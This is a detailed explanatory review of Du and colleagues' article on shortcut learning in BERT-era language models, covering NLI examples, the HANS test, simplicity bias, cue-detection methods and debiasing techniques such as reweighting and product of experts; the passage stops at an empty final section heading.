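# "Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding" by Mengnan Du and co-authors

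## The article and what it means by a shortcut

Natural language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out what sentences mean. Researchers measure progress by the share of examples a model gets right on test sets with thousands of examples. By the early 2020s, language models had passed the human score on several of these tests, but they did much worse on slightly different kinds of sentences. One explanation is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but has no necessary connection with the task. For example, if most sentence pairs containing "not" are contradictions, then "not" is a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies heavily on such cues instead of features that hold up when the data change. An older name for it is the Clever Hans effect, after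 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary signals from its handler.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on this problem. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published it online on 21 December 2023 and in print in the January 2024 issue (volume 67, number 1, pages 110–120). The article contains no new experiments, though Mengnan Du led two of the studies it cites repeatedly. Its central claim is that shortcut learning is a major reason why language models lack robustness, meaning they lose accuracy when the data distribution shifts or when someone alters the input to mislead them.

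### Which models the article is about

Du and colleagues focus on what they call medium-sized models, which typically have fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main examples are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa, whose larger version has 355 million parameters. The tasks are mostly question answering, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A shorter section near the end covers much larger models that people use by writing prompts, such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

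This makes the title a little misleading now. In 2026 "large language model" usually means a system that follows open-ended instructions, writes at length and handles many tasks without separate training for each. BERT does none of this. In the studies under review, it gets extra training on one task, then takes in a short text and either outputs one of a few fixed labels or marks a span of the text as the answer. Du and colleagues' claim that LLMs "have ignored the syntax" in the tasks they perform therefore rests on evidence from models of BERT's generation, and applying it to current systems would need further argument.

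### The task and the training

Most of the examples come from natural language inference (NLI). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe NLI as deciding whether a premise sentence entails (implies the truth of) a hypothesis sentence. The usual datasets have three labels. Given the premise "A man is playing the cello on stage", the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" is an entailment, "The stage is empty" is a contradiction, and "The man plays for a living" is neutral, because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out. MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with 392,702 training pairs, recurs throughout this literature.

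A model like BERT is trained for this task in two stages. In pre-training, it processes a large body of unlabelled text and learns to fill in hidden words (BERT also learns to predict whether one sentence follows another). Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of a single task. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method for sentence pairs. The engineer joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence with a special marker, takes the vector the model computes for that marker, and feeds it to a small new classifier that outputs a label. The classifier starts untrained and learns about inference only from the labelled pairs.

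Prompting needs no new classifier. In the version that Utama and colleagues use, the premise, a question mark, a gap and the hypothesis form a single text. The model's probabilities for "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap serve as its probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. This can work without labelled examples, or an engineer can fine-tune the model on prompts of this form. With GPT-3, the parameters stay fixed, and the prompt contains instructions, a few worked examples, or both.

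Standard fine-tuning follows empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given *n* training inputs *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it looks for the parameters θ of the model *f* that minimize the average error

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ( *f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Nothing in this average depends on how the model arrived at an answer. A model that labels a pair correctly because of the word "not" pays the same small penalty as one that has worked out the meaning.

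The usual way of testing has the same blind spot. Researchers split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so any cue that works in the first works in the second. Du and colleagues write the contrast between this and a harder test in two lines, with *X* for the inputs, *Y* for the labels and *P* for their joint distribution:

In-distribution (they write IID): P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

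Out-of-distribution (OOD): P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

Du and co-authors report that BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, loses more than 20% of its accuracy when it moves from the first kind of test to the second. They conclude that such models have, to some extent, "solved the dataset rather than the underlying task".

The second line is very broad, though. Two distributions can differ because the test uses rarer words or longer sentences, or comes from an unfamiliar subject, and any of these may lower a model's accuracy even if it hasn't used a shortcut. A fall in OOD accuracy therefore does not by itself establish that shortcuts caused it. The change that matters for shortcut learning is a weakened or reversed link between a cue and a label. Du and colleagues noted in 2022 that spurious correlation is only one of several kinds of shift that can cause trouble, but they left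 this remark out of the revised text.

### Three kinds of feature

Du and colleagues sort the features a model can learn into useless, non-robust and robust ones. They don't define useless features, but an example would be whether the premise has an even number of letters, which doesn't help a model predict entailment. Non-robust features are the shortcuts. They help on test data from the same distribution as the training data, but they fail on out-of-distribution data and leave the model open to attack. In one study they cite, adding distracting text to multiple-choice reading problems greatly reduced BERT's performance. Robust features are those of "high-level semantic understanding", which survive changes in the input. In 2022 Du and colleagues credited this division to a 2019 paper on adversarial examples by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, but the later version of their article doesn't include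 the citation.

Du and co-authors define shortcut learning as what happens when a model relies heavily on non-robust features and fails to learn robust ones. But a model may also rely on non-robust features after learning robust ones in pre-training. McCoy and colleagues think this probably happened with their fine-tuned BERT. It got 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the second sentence swaps subject and object. Yet other work had shown that the same pre-trained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which takes some grasp of which noun is the subject. The difference matters for repairing a model, since it should be easier to get a model to use what it has already learned than to teach it something new.

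The definition also sets no threshold for "highly", and whether a feature counts as robust depends on the test. Suppose two teams collect NLI data by the same method, and in both datasets "not" appears mostly in contradictions. A model that relies on "not" will transfer well from one dataset to the other, and the test will count as OOD if the topics differ. A test can reveal the shortcut only if its data lacks that correlation.

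*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of shortcuts before the review did, though neither version of the review cites it. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and describes examples from image recognition, language and game-playing agents. It also distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but fails even on new data from the same distribution. The three-way division in Du and colleagues has no obvious place for overfitting.

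### Four kinds of shortcut

Du and colleagues list four representative kinds of shortcut and call each a "bias". The simplest is lexical bias, in which certain words, usually function words, numbers or negations, are associated with certain labels. NLI models tend to answer "contradiction" when they see "no" or "never". Such a model would mislabel the premise "The shop was closed" and the hypothesis "The shop was not open" as a contradiction, when the correct label is entailment.

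Overlap bias occurs in tasks with two texts, because the cue is how many words they share. In reading comprehension, a model can pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take its answer from there. If the passage is "Ortiz inspected the bridge. Lind's crew fixed it a week later" and the question is "Who repaired the bridge?", a model that matches words would answer Ortiz instead of Lind's crew.

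Position bias arises when the answers in a training set appear in the same place. If every training passage has its answer in the first sentence, a question-answering model can learn to search only there. It will then miss an answer in the third sentence, even if that answer is plainly worded.

The article discusses the fourth kind, style bias, most briefly and doesn't tie it to a particular task. A style of writing can correlate with a label even though it has nothing to do with meaning. For example, if most favourable film reviews in the training data are formal and most hostile ones use slang, a model might score a formal negative review as positive. An attacker could exploit this by rewriting a text in another style without changing its content.

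### One example in full

The premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer", because the hypothesis reverses who encouraged whom. It is less clear whether to label the pair neutral or a contradiction. The actor may have encouraged the lawyer too, although most readers would take the premise to suggest otherwise. McCoy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a pair of this form and merged the two labels into one, "non-entailment".

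A model that counts shared words gets this pair wrong. All five words of the hypothesis, "The actor encouraged the lawyer", occur in the premise, so the model predicts "entailment". It also predicts "entailment" for "The lawyer encouraged the actor", which has the same five words. This second prediction is correct, because that hypothesis does follow from the premise.

| Hypothesis | Words shared with the premise | Word-counting model | Correct answer |
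|---|---|---|---|
| The actor encouraged the lawyer | 5 of 5 | entailment | non-entailment |
| The lawyer encouraged the actor | 5 of 5 | entailment | entailment |

Changing the threshold cannot help, because the count is the same in both rows. Telling them apart requires using both the passive construction in the premise and the order of the nouns in the hypothesis, and counting words ignores both.

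BERT behaved this way on pairs of the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, where it scored about 84%, and then tested it on HANS, a test set they had built around such cases. With passive premises, it got 100% of the true entailments right and 0% of the false ones. An ordinary MNLI test would hardly have shown the problem. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) note in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that the word-overlap rule often gives the right label in the MNLI training set and almost never the wrong one. But BERT doesn't rely only on word overlap. On another pattern with full overlap, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", it correctly rejected 39% of the pairs, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing but above the zero that a model using only word overlap would score.

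### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Du and colleagues posted a first version on 25 August 2022 and a revised one on 7 May 2023, by which time the magazine had accepted the article. The printed article follows the revision closely. The first version was subtitled "A Survey" and had almost nothing on prompting. Du and colleagues acknowledged this gap in a note on limitations, and in the appendix they cited Utama and colleagues as evidence that models fine-tuned with prompts also learn shortcuts.

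The revision expanded that paragraph into a full section and added that the article is mainly about models with under a billion parameters. The new section relies on four studies from 2021 and 2022, and Du and co-authors call for a more thorough evaluation of prompting. The section is a first look at the subject and is much less developed than the material on fine-tuning.

The conclusion changed more. In 2022 the authors ended by summarizing the causes and remedies they had surveyed and pointing to related fields. In 2023 they added a "key takeaway" that purely data-driven training is insufficient for high-level language understanding and that developers should combine it with domain knowledge. The first version already included this idea in a passage on why models prefer shortcuts, where the authors attributed it to Walid Saba's 2021 essay "Machine learning won't solve natural language understanding".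 They removed the reference to Saba in the revision.

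## Why models learn shortcuts and how they are detected

Du and colleagues trace shortcut learning to skewed training data, the training procedure, and the model's size and pre-training. The first two causes work together, because a model can benefit from a cue only if the cue predicts labels in the data, and something in the training procedure must make the model prefer that cue to better features.

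### Skewed data

Much NLI data comes from crowdworkers who see a premise and write three hypotheses for it: one that is definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for the workers' habits in MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions. Workers tended to write entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and neutral hypotheses by adding a cause or a purpose. They tended to write contradictions by using "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

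To test how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the single words and adjacent word pairs in the hypotheses. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing, and always guessing the most common label gives 34–35% accuracy. The classifier reached 67% on SNLI and 52–54% on MNLI's two test sets.

They then split each test set into pairs this classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full NLI models, all older than BERT, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They may, but the gap could also arise because pairs that are hard to classify without the premise are also harder with it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 study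 in which Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use hypothesis-only cues. The 67% is therefore good evidence that the dataset contains these cues, but weaker evidence that models rely on them.

The review also attributes overlap bias to crowdworkers, since deleting words from a premise is a quick way to write an entailed hypothesis. Data from SNLI and MNLI support this, though only a small share of examples show the pattern. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, together well under 1% of the training pairs. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut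 based on negation while keeping the overlap shortcut.

### The preference for simple features

Data like these contain shortcuts, but they usually contain better features too. Du and colleagues use simplicity bias to explain why models learn the shortcuts instead. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to learn the simplest feature that works.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure how simple each feature is. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is a feature that predicts the label perfectly on its own. A single cut-off on the simplest feature separates the two classes. The classes alternate in bands along the other features, so a classifier needs several cut-offs. A feature's complexity is the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy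 with it.

Researchers tested whether a trained network used a feature by shuffling that feature's values across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Yet networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones, so they were capable of learning them. In another experiment, the simple feature could give only 95% accuracy, while the banded features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95%.

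Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *k* units. Only two inputs carry information, one simple and one with three bands. After training, with high probability, the weights on the simple input are close to 2/√*k* in size, while those on the banded input are at most of order 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*). The weights on the simple input are therefore larger by a factor of at least roughly √*d*. A rough explanation is that, early in training, the simple input pushes its weights steadily in one direction because its average differs between the classes. In the banded input, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and 1, so both classes average zero and the pushes nearly cancel.

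None of these datasets contains language. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such studies use semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Spotting "not" is presumably simpler than working out what it negates, but this sense of "simpler" is much looser than a count of linear pieces. The review nevertheless describes models in general as relying mainly on the simplest features and staying "invariant to complex predictive features". BERT doesn't fit the extreme version of this claim, since its results on HANS showed that it doesn't rely on word overlap alone.

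Du and colleagues are more careful later, when they say there is still no solid theory of why LLMs learn shortcuts. But they seem to confuse two papers in that passage. They attribute "gradient starvation", in which features learned early slow down the learning of others, to a 2022 paper by Gal Vardi and colleagues. Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient methods can lead two-layer networks to solutions that small perturbations easily fool, even when robust solutions exist. *Gradient Starvation* is the title of a different paper, by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues.

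### Early learning in reading comprehension

The evidence for language is more direct. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took passages and questions from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and made two versions of each item. The challenging version requires the model to recognize a paraphrase. For instance, the question is "When did Luther graduate?", and the passage gives one date for entering university and another for receiving a master's degree. In the shortcut version, they deleted the sentence with the first date, so the model can answer by picking the only date left. They also built a second dataset for word matching, where they made the shortcut version by adding back a sentence that shares most of its words with the question.

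They first trained BERT on each version separately. On the first dataset, BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 score of 90% on the shortcut questions and 350 steps on the challenging ones. F1 measures how much the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. They also limited how many units of BERT's last hidden layer could contribute to the answer. BERT needed 96 units to reach 91% on the shortcut questions and 384 on the challenging ones.

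Lai and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of shortcut and challenging questions. In every mixture, performance on shortcut questions rose first. When only 10% of the training questions had shortcuts, the gap between the F1 scores of BiDAF, an older model, on the two kinds of questions later narrowed from 0.27 to 0.24. When 90% had shortcuts, its score on challenging questions barely changed during the next 800 steps. BiDAF's final score on challenging questions was 69% after training on those alone, and 55% when 90% of the training questions had shortcuts. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut answers most questions, the remaining errors are too few to make the model learn anything harder.

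This is plausible, but raising the share of shortcut questions from 0% to 90% also cuts the number that require paraphrasing from 6,306 to about 630. Some of the drop may therefore come from less practice with paraphrasing rather than interference from the shortcut. Even so, the experiment is closer to the review's subject than the work on simplicity bias is. Its result is also milder, since the models learned shortcuts first and learned them better but didn't ignore everything else.

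### Tests that break the cue

The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to build a test on which it fails. The HANS dataset does this for three rules about word overlap. The first rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The second is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The lawyer danced" would wrongly follow from "The senator near the lawyer danced". The third is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "The actor slept" would wrongly follow from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

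For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model can't find the answer just by knowing, for example, that books don't read students.

On HANS, BERT was nearly perfect where the rules give the right answer and far below chance where they give the wrong one. This suggests that BERT was relying on the rules, because a model that merely found the sentences strange would have no obvious reason to err in one direction. Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%).

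HANS can show that a model behaves as if it followed these rules, but not that it follows exactly these rules. BERT's errors, for example, were uneven. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected conclusions like "The doctor resigned" 49% of the time but never rejected ones like "The lawyer danced", which don't follow either. A test like this also catches only the shortcuts that its designers have thought of.

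The review's second kind of test is the adversarial attack, which changes an input to mislead the model. It cites Lai and colleagues as an example, but they ran no attacks. Niven and Kao (2019) come closer to an attack in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

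The best run of BERT's larger version reached 77%, three points below untrained humans. Niven and Kao suspected that the warrants alone revealed the answer. In 64% of items, "not" appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. BERT's best score was 71% with only the warrants, 75% with the warrants and the reason, and 73% with the warrants and the claim. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and say that cues account for the whole 77%. The sum isn't very convincing, because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition. Adding either the reason or the claim to the warrants lowered the median score.

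Their adversarial test is much stronger. They copied each item, negated the claim and swapped the correct answer. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. The text of the two versions differs only in the claim, so a model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and gets exactly one right. BERT's median score was 50% and its best was 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion holds for this experiment, though BERT had only 1,210 original training examples.

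Du and colleagues write that cues such as "not", "do", "is" and "will not" could mainly explain how BERT-like models perform on NLI, but neither source they cite shows this. The cues come from Niven and Kao's argument task, not from NLI, and Gururangan and colleagues didn't test BERT. There is other evidence that BERT uses negation as a cue in NLI.

### Does word order matter?

A third approach removes information that a competent reader should need, such as word order. In 2020 Thang Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in test inputs and checked whether fine-tuned BERT-based classifiers changed their answers. On many tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues pre-trained models on sentences whose words had been shuffled. After fine-tuning, these models still reached high accuracy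 on many tasks.

Du and colleagues base their claim that LLMs ignore syntax on these two studies, and add that word co-occurrence statistics can almost explain the models' success. The claim about syntax goes too far. A film review containing "dull" and "tedious" is still recognizably negative after its words are shuffled, so a model that understands syntax could give the same answer. Stable predictions show that the examples didn't require word order. Sinha and colleagues show that a model can score highly without pre-training on normal sentences, which leaves open what a normally pre-trained model does with the word order it has learned.

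Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 with the paper *Word Order Does Matter*. They found that the models pre-trained on shuffled text still held information about the original order. This was partly because the earlier work had shuffled whole words before splitting rare ones into pieces, as language models do. If "unhelpful" becomes "un", "help" and "ful", those pieces stay together in the right order, and the model can learn something about order from them. Some information survived even when the shuffling came after the split, because a sentence's length is statistically related to the words it contains. They also showed that various tasks outside GLUE do require word order, often to an extent that models can't learn through fine-tuning.

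The HANS results support the narrower claim that, when word overlap and syntax point to different answers, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI often fails to use the syntax it has probably learned. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the training data, because MNLI doesn't make clear how subjects and objects affect inference.

### Looking at which words count

Feature attribution starts from a single prediction and gives each input word a score for its contribution. The method that matters most in the review is Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, often a sequence of empty word vectors. It then moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's output *F* responds to each component *i* along the way:

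IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full input). Each word is represented by a vector, so the word's score is the sum of its components' scores. The scores of all the words add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). If the probability of "contradiction" is 0.30 at the baseline and 0.90 for the full input pair, the scores add up to 0.60, and a score of 0.45 for "not" accounts for three quarters of the rise.

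Mengnan Du also led a 2021 study that applied this method to BERT-based models. The researchers ranked the words in the training data by a measure that is high when a word is both frequent and strongly tied to a label. The scores have a long-tailed distribution, with a few high-scoring words in the head and many low-scoring words in the tail. The models put most weight on words in the head, including function words and negations, and learned little from the tail. The researchers also found that models learn these shortcuts very early in training, as Lai and colleagues found for reading comprehension.

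A high attribution score doesn't prove that a word is a shortcut. "Not" often turns an entailment into a contradiction, so a careful reader would give it weight too. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Attribution is better for suggesting which cues to test than for determining whether a model misuses them. The same is true of a related method that traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it most. The review reports that, for NLI, these examples tend to share artifacts such as high word overlap.

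### Editing the cue out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a cue predicts a dataset's labels and whether a model uses it, since the first can be true without the second. To find predictive cues, a language model reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for a given sentence pair. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data. This reduced 625 proposals to ten cues, including word overlap and negation.

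For each cue, Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether the classifier overpredicts the associated label on pairs where the cue is present but the label is wrong. Then they intervene. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the cue disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is the change in the classifier's probability for the label that the cue points to:

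Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

A model counts as using a cue if Δ*p* averages below −3 percentage points and the change is statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same results in all three training runs. The table shows half of the cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

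| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p* (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
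| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

Of the ten cues, the one in the last row has the strongest link to its label, yet the test found no significant use of it by either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue that correlates with a label in the data. They are right about the general point, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue still lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. Since the cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few pairs to reach significance. The three cues that BERT used and RoBERTa didn't are better evidence, because removing each of them shifted RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points.

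The edits also change more than the cue being tested. When several cues occur in the same pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so Δ*p* can overstate the effect of any one of them. Removing word overlap requires rewording much of the pair, and the new wording may cause some of the change. The edits mostly preserve meaning, and in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. A bigger limitation is that the method only finds cues that fit in a line of code, which excludes style, one of the four kinds of shortcut in the review.

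## How the surveyed methods reduce shortcut use, and how well they work

Once researchers have found a shortcut, they can try to train a model that relies on it less, which they call debiasing. Du and colleagues review eight kinds of debiasing method and divide them into data-centric and model-centric ones. They count reweighting as data-centric, although it changes how much each example matters in training rather than the data itself. The table sorts the methods by what they change and by whether an engineer must know the shortcut beforehand.

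| Method | What it changes | Must the shortcut be known? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and augmentation | data | usually for augmentation, not for filtering |
| Splitting data into environments | grouping of the data | no, but its link to the label must vary between groups |
| Example reweighting | weight of each example | not always |
| Adversarial training | training objective | yes, if the aim is to remove a particular cue |
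| Explanation regularization | training objective | yes |
| Contrastive learning | training objective | the method must tell relevant words from irrelevant ones |
| Confidence regularization | training objective | not always |
| Product of experts | training objective | not always |

Filtering deletes examples that a set of baseline models can solve through artifacts. Augmentation adds examples, such as passive versions of active sentences. The resulting dataset may still contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) point out in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* that a model can easily solve the HANS challenge set after training on similar examples, so augmentation can also make a challenge set less informative.

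Another approach splits the training data into "environments" in which the link between cue and label varies. If "not" strongly predicts contradiction in one environment and weakly in another, the training objective favours features whose link to the label is the same in both.

Adversarial training attaches a second classifier to the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into vectors. This classifier learns to predict the artifact from the vectors, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make this prediction fail but still work for the main task. In another version, a generator alters texts to raise the model's loss, and the model then trains on the altered texts.

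Explanation regularization penalizes the model during training for relying on words other than those that people judged to justify the label. In contrastive learning, the model compares each text with two copies, one with the relevant words masked and one with the irrelevant words masked. It learns to treat the original as similar to the copy that keeps the relevant words and different from the other copy. This works only if the method has identified the relevant words correctly.

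The remaining three methods use a bias-only model, which is restricted to predicting labels from shortcuts. To capture word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. To capture cues in the hypothesis, researchers use a classifier that receives only the hypothesis. Below, *b* stands for the bias-only model's probabilities and *p* for the main model's, and the subscript *c* marks the correct label.

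### Example reweighting

Reweighting starts by training the bias-only model and recording *b*_c for every training example. The main model then trains with the loss

−(1 − *b*_c) log *p*_c.

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the example has a weight of 0.10. If the probability is 0.05, the weight is 0.95. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) proposed a stronger version, debiased focal loss, which raises the weight to a power γ. With γ = 2, the two weights become 0.01 and about 0.90.

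### Confidence regularization

Reweighting nearly discards the examples that a shortcut can solve. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep them but teach the model to be less sure about them. They first train a "teacher" model in the standard way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities *t* according to how well the bias-only model does on each example:

*s*ⱼ = *t*ⱼ^(1 − *b*_c) / Σₖ *t*ₖ^(1 − *b*_c)

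Finally, they train a new model of the same design to reproduce the flattened probabilities *s* instead of the original labels.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If *b*_c is 0.90, the targets become about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The correct label still has the highest target, but the new model learns not to be confident. If *b*_c is 0.05, the correct label's target is about 0.89.

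With BERT-base, this raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left accuracy on the MNLI development set at 84.3%. Knowledge of the shortcut explains only part of the gain, because copying the teacher without any flattening alone raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

### Product of experts

Several groups developed product of experts for this purpose at about the same time. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, describe the idea as training the main model on what the bias-only model fails to predict. In the version of Clark and colleagues, the bias-only model trains first and its parameters then stay fixed. For each example, the method combines the two models' outputs:

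*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products so they add up to 1. Training computes the loss from *p̂* but updates only the main model.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let *x*_b be the shortcut features of an input and *x*_r everything else. If *x*_b and *x*_r are independent given the label *y*, then

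P(*y* | *x*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*_r) P(*x*_b | *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*_r) P(*y* | *x*_b) / P(*y*).

MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so P(*y*) can be dropped. The bias-only model gives P(*y* | *x*_b), which leaves the main model to learn P(*y* | *x*_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the two wrong labels 0.30 each. On its own, its loss would be −log 0.40, or about 0.92. The table shows what happens when the bias-only model is right and when it is wrong. Each list begins with the correct label.

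| Shortcut points to | Bias-only probabilities | Products | Combined probability of correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the correct label | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.360, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| a wrong label | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.020, 0.270, 0.015 | 0.07 | 2.7 |

The main model can barely reduce the loss when the shortcut is right, because the pair already predicts the correct label. When the shortcut is wrong, it can reduce the loss only by becoming much more confident in the correct label. In the gradient that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give, each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − *p̂*_c. For the example, this factor would be 0.60 in ordinary training. With the product, it is about 0.08 when the shortcut is right and 0.93 when it is wrong. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds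 as usual.

At test time, engineers drop the bias-only model and use the main model alone. Keeping it would bring the shortcut back.

Product of experts can handle some cues for which reweighting barely helps. Clark and colleagues added a marker to MNLI hypotheses that mostly ruled out one label without indicating which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.50 on nearly every example, so reweighting assigned almost all examples the same weight. When the markers were random at test time, an older NLI model scored 68% with standard training, 70% with reweighting and 77% with product of experts.

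The independence assumption is a weak point. In another experiment, a second marker indicated when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model in those cases, and at test time it gave the shortcut's label only 22.5% instead of the neutral 33%. Clark and colleagues fixed this by having the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each input, but with BERT this version reached only 64.0% on HANS, compared with 67.9% for the plain product.

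### When nobody has identified the shortcut

All three methods need a bias-only model, and building one by hand requires knowing the shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) avoid this requirement by using the fact that models tend to learn shortcuts first. They train a copy of BERT on just 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs (passes through the data). This shallow model serves as the bias-only model for the remaining examples.

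The shallow model worked about as well on HANS as a model hand-built around word overlap. Reweighting reached 68.6% with the shallow model and 69.2% with the overlap model. The shallow model may also protect against more than one shortcut. With confidence regularization, it improved accuracy on four other NLI datasets, while the overlap model slightly lowered accuracy on two of them.

A shallow model can't distinguish examples with shortcuts from examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, so training neglects both. With product of experts, accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%.

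### How much the methods help

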